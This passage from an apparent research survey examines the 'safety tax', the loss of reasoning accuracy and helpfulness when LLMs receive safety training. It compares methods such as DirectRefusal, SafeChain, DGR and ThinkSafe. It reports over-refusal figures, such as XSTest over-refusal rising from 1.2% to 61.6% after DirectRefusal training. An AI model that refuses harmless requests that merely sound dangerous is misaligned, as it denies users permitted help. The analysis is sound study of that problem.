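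This is good evidence that the earlier models were not at a hard limit, but weaker evidence that single-purpose prompts held them back. The baselines learned from existing response data, whereas MORA sampled new responses from the model it was training. The scaling experiment added more data as well as more combined prompts. Training on an equal number of new responses to the original prompts would separate the effect of combined prompts from the effects of new responses and more data.

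The test prompts also make the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness easier to avoid. The harmlessness scores come from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the helpfulness scores come from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. A model that can distinguish the two sets could in principle do very well on both, so this plot doesn't imply a ceiling at 54%. The main text also has no over-refusal test, so it doesn't show whether MORA shifted the XSTest frontier too or became safer partly by refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

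### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

Since 2025, several groups have measured the cost of safety as lost accuracy on mathematics, science and other benchmarks. This avoids some ambiguity about what counts as helpful, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is a loss under any definition of helpfulness. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) named this loss the "safety tax". Researchers usually measure it by comparing one model before and after safety training, so it is not necessarily the trade-off between two points on a frontier.

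Huang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the 32B reasoning model s1.1 on 1,000 safety examples, using two datasets. DirectRefusal has short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of thought. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on the 7B version, and *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports similar ones on small Qwen3 models.

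| Model | Safety data | Safe responses | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 39.6% → 99.2% | 63.4% → 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 39.6% → 69.2% | 63.4% → 56.3% |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 38.3% → 99.5% | 57.8% → 18.5% |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 38.3% → 96.3% | 57.8% → 48.7% |
| s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | 38.3% → 98.4% | 57.8% → 21.1% |
| s1.1-7B | R1-ACT, rewritten | 38.3% → 98.4% | 57.8% → 42.3% |
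| Qwen3-1.7B | DirectRefusal | 47.3% → 61.5% | 64.9% → 64.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ThinkSafe | 47.3% → 71.3% | 64.9% → 64.4% |

The groups used different benchmarks, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

The 32B model's results look like a knee. Choosing at random between the original model and the DirectRefusal model, in the ratio that matches SafeChain's safety, would give about 48% accuracy, well below SafeChain's 56.3%. But these are two datasets with one model each, not a sweep. On LIMO, another 32B model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 49.5% to 41.4% and did not make the model safer, as the share of harmful responses rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

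Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own. Their remedy, DGR, has the model restate the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words before it is trained on them. DGR keeps the original text if a restatement is too long or turns into commentary on the task. With the R1-ACT data, this cut the loss of accuracy from 36.7 points to 15.5 with no change in safety. Accuracy also fell more when the training data moved the model further from its original distribution. Rewriting may also help in other ways, such as by replacing DirectRefusal's fixed, short reasoning, which could teach a model to stop thinking too soon.

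ThinkSafe goes further and has the model write its own safety data. It adds a refusal instruction to each harmful prompt, keeps the responses that a safety classifier accepts, and trains the model on them together with its own responses to harmless prompts. With ThinkSafe, Qwen3-1.7B was safer on HarmBench (the test in the table) and slightly more accurate than with DirectRefusal.

The Qwen3 results also show that safety training can leave reasoning almost unchanged while sharply increasing over-refusal. DirectRefusal barely changed the 1.7B model's reasoning but raised its over-refusal rate on XSTest from 1.2% to 61.6%, compared with 2.0% for ThinkSafe. At 4B, accuracy only fell from 74.5% to 74.3%, while over-refusal rose from 0.8% to 32%. A plot with reasoning accuracy on the helpfulness axis would show almost no loss of helpfulness from DirectRefusal.

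Sun and colleagues protect reasoning during training itself. Each update combines a safety gradient g_s with a reasoning gradient g_r. When the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r.

With the projection, the safety part of the update no longer reduces the reasoning score on the training data, to a first approximation. In the 7B experiment, average safety rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while average general ability fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 93.1% with the projection and 90.6% without it, so the projection seems to help modestly.

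They also trained the 671B model DeepSeek-R1, which raised its share of safe answers on one benchmark from 94.6% to 98.8% and lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 86.6% to 85.3%. The model is far larger than the 7B class behind most published frontiers, but it is again a single checkpoint. Over-refusal in the 7B model still rose from 4.67% to 22.33%, even with benign training data, although the paper describes the safety tax as effectively eliminated.

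### Is the price unavoidable?

Some researchers treat a loss of ability as inherent in safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says in its definition of the safety tax that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, and notes that a slight drawback remains even after mitigation. Huang, Hu and colleagues claim only that the trade-off seems unavoidable in the sequential pipeline they tested. The later results partly fit this view, since DGR still left the 7B model 9 to 16 points below its original accuracy.

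A loss that persists under several methods may still come from something those methods share. The loss varies too much to be a fixed consequence of safety. With R1-ACT, changing the wording of the training data let the same model reach the same safety with less than half the loss. There is also no obvious reason why refusing to help with a crime should make a model worse at algebra. Xie and colleagues found that as few as 10 examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. The evidence therefore favors the view that much of the measured loss in reasoning ability comes from current methods.

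The case that safety unavoidably reduces helpfulness is stronger when the request itself is dangerous or ambiguous. If helpfulness means compliance, refusing a dangerous request lowers it by definition. Ambiguity forces a tradeoff even under a more sensible definition. Suppose 100 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, in exactly the same words, and five of them want to hurt someone. No training method can make a model answer the other 95 in full and refuse those five, because the model receives the same text each time. A partial answer that names the dangerous combinations and explains how to avoid them could serve most of the 95 and give the five much less help. It would shift the frontier outward, but anyone with a legitimate need for the missing details would still get a less helpful answer.
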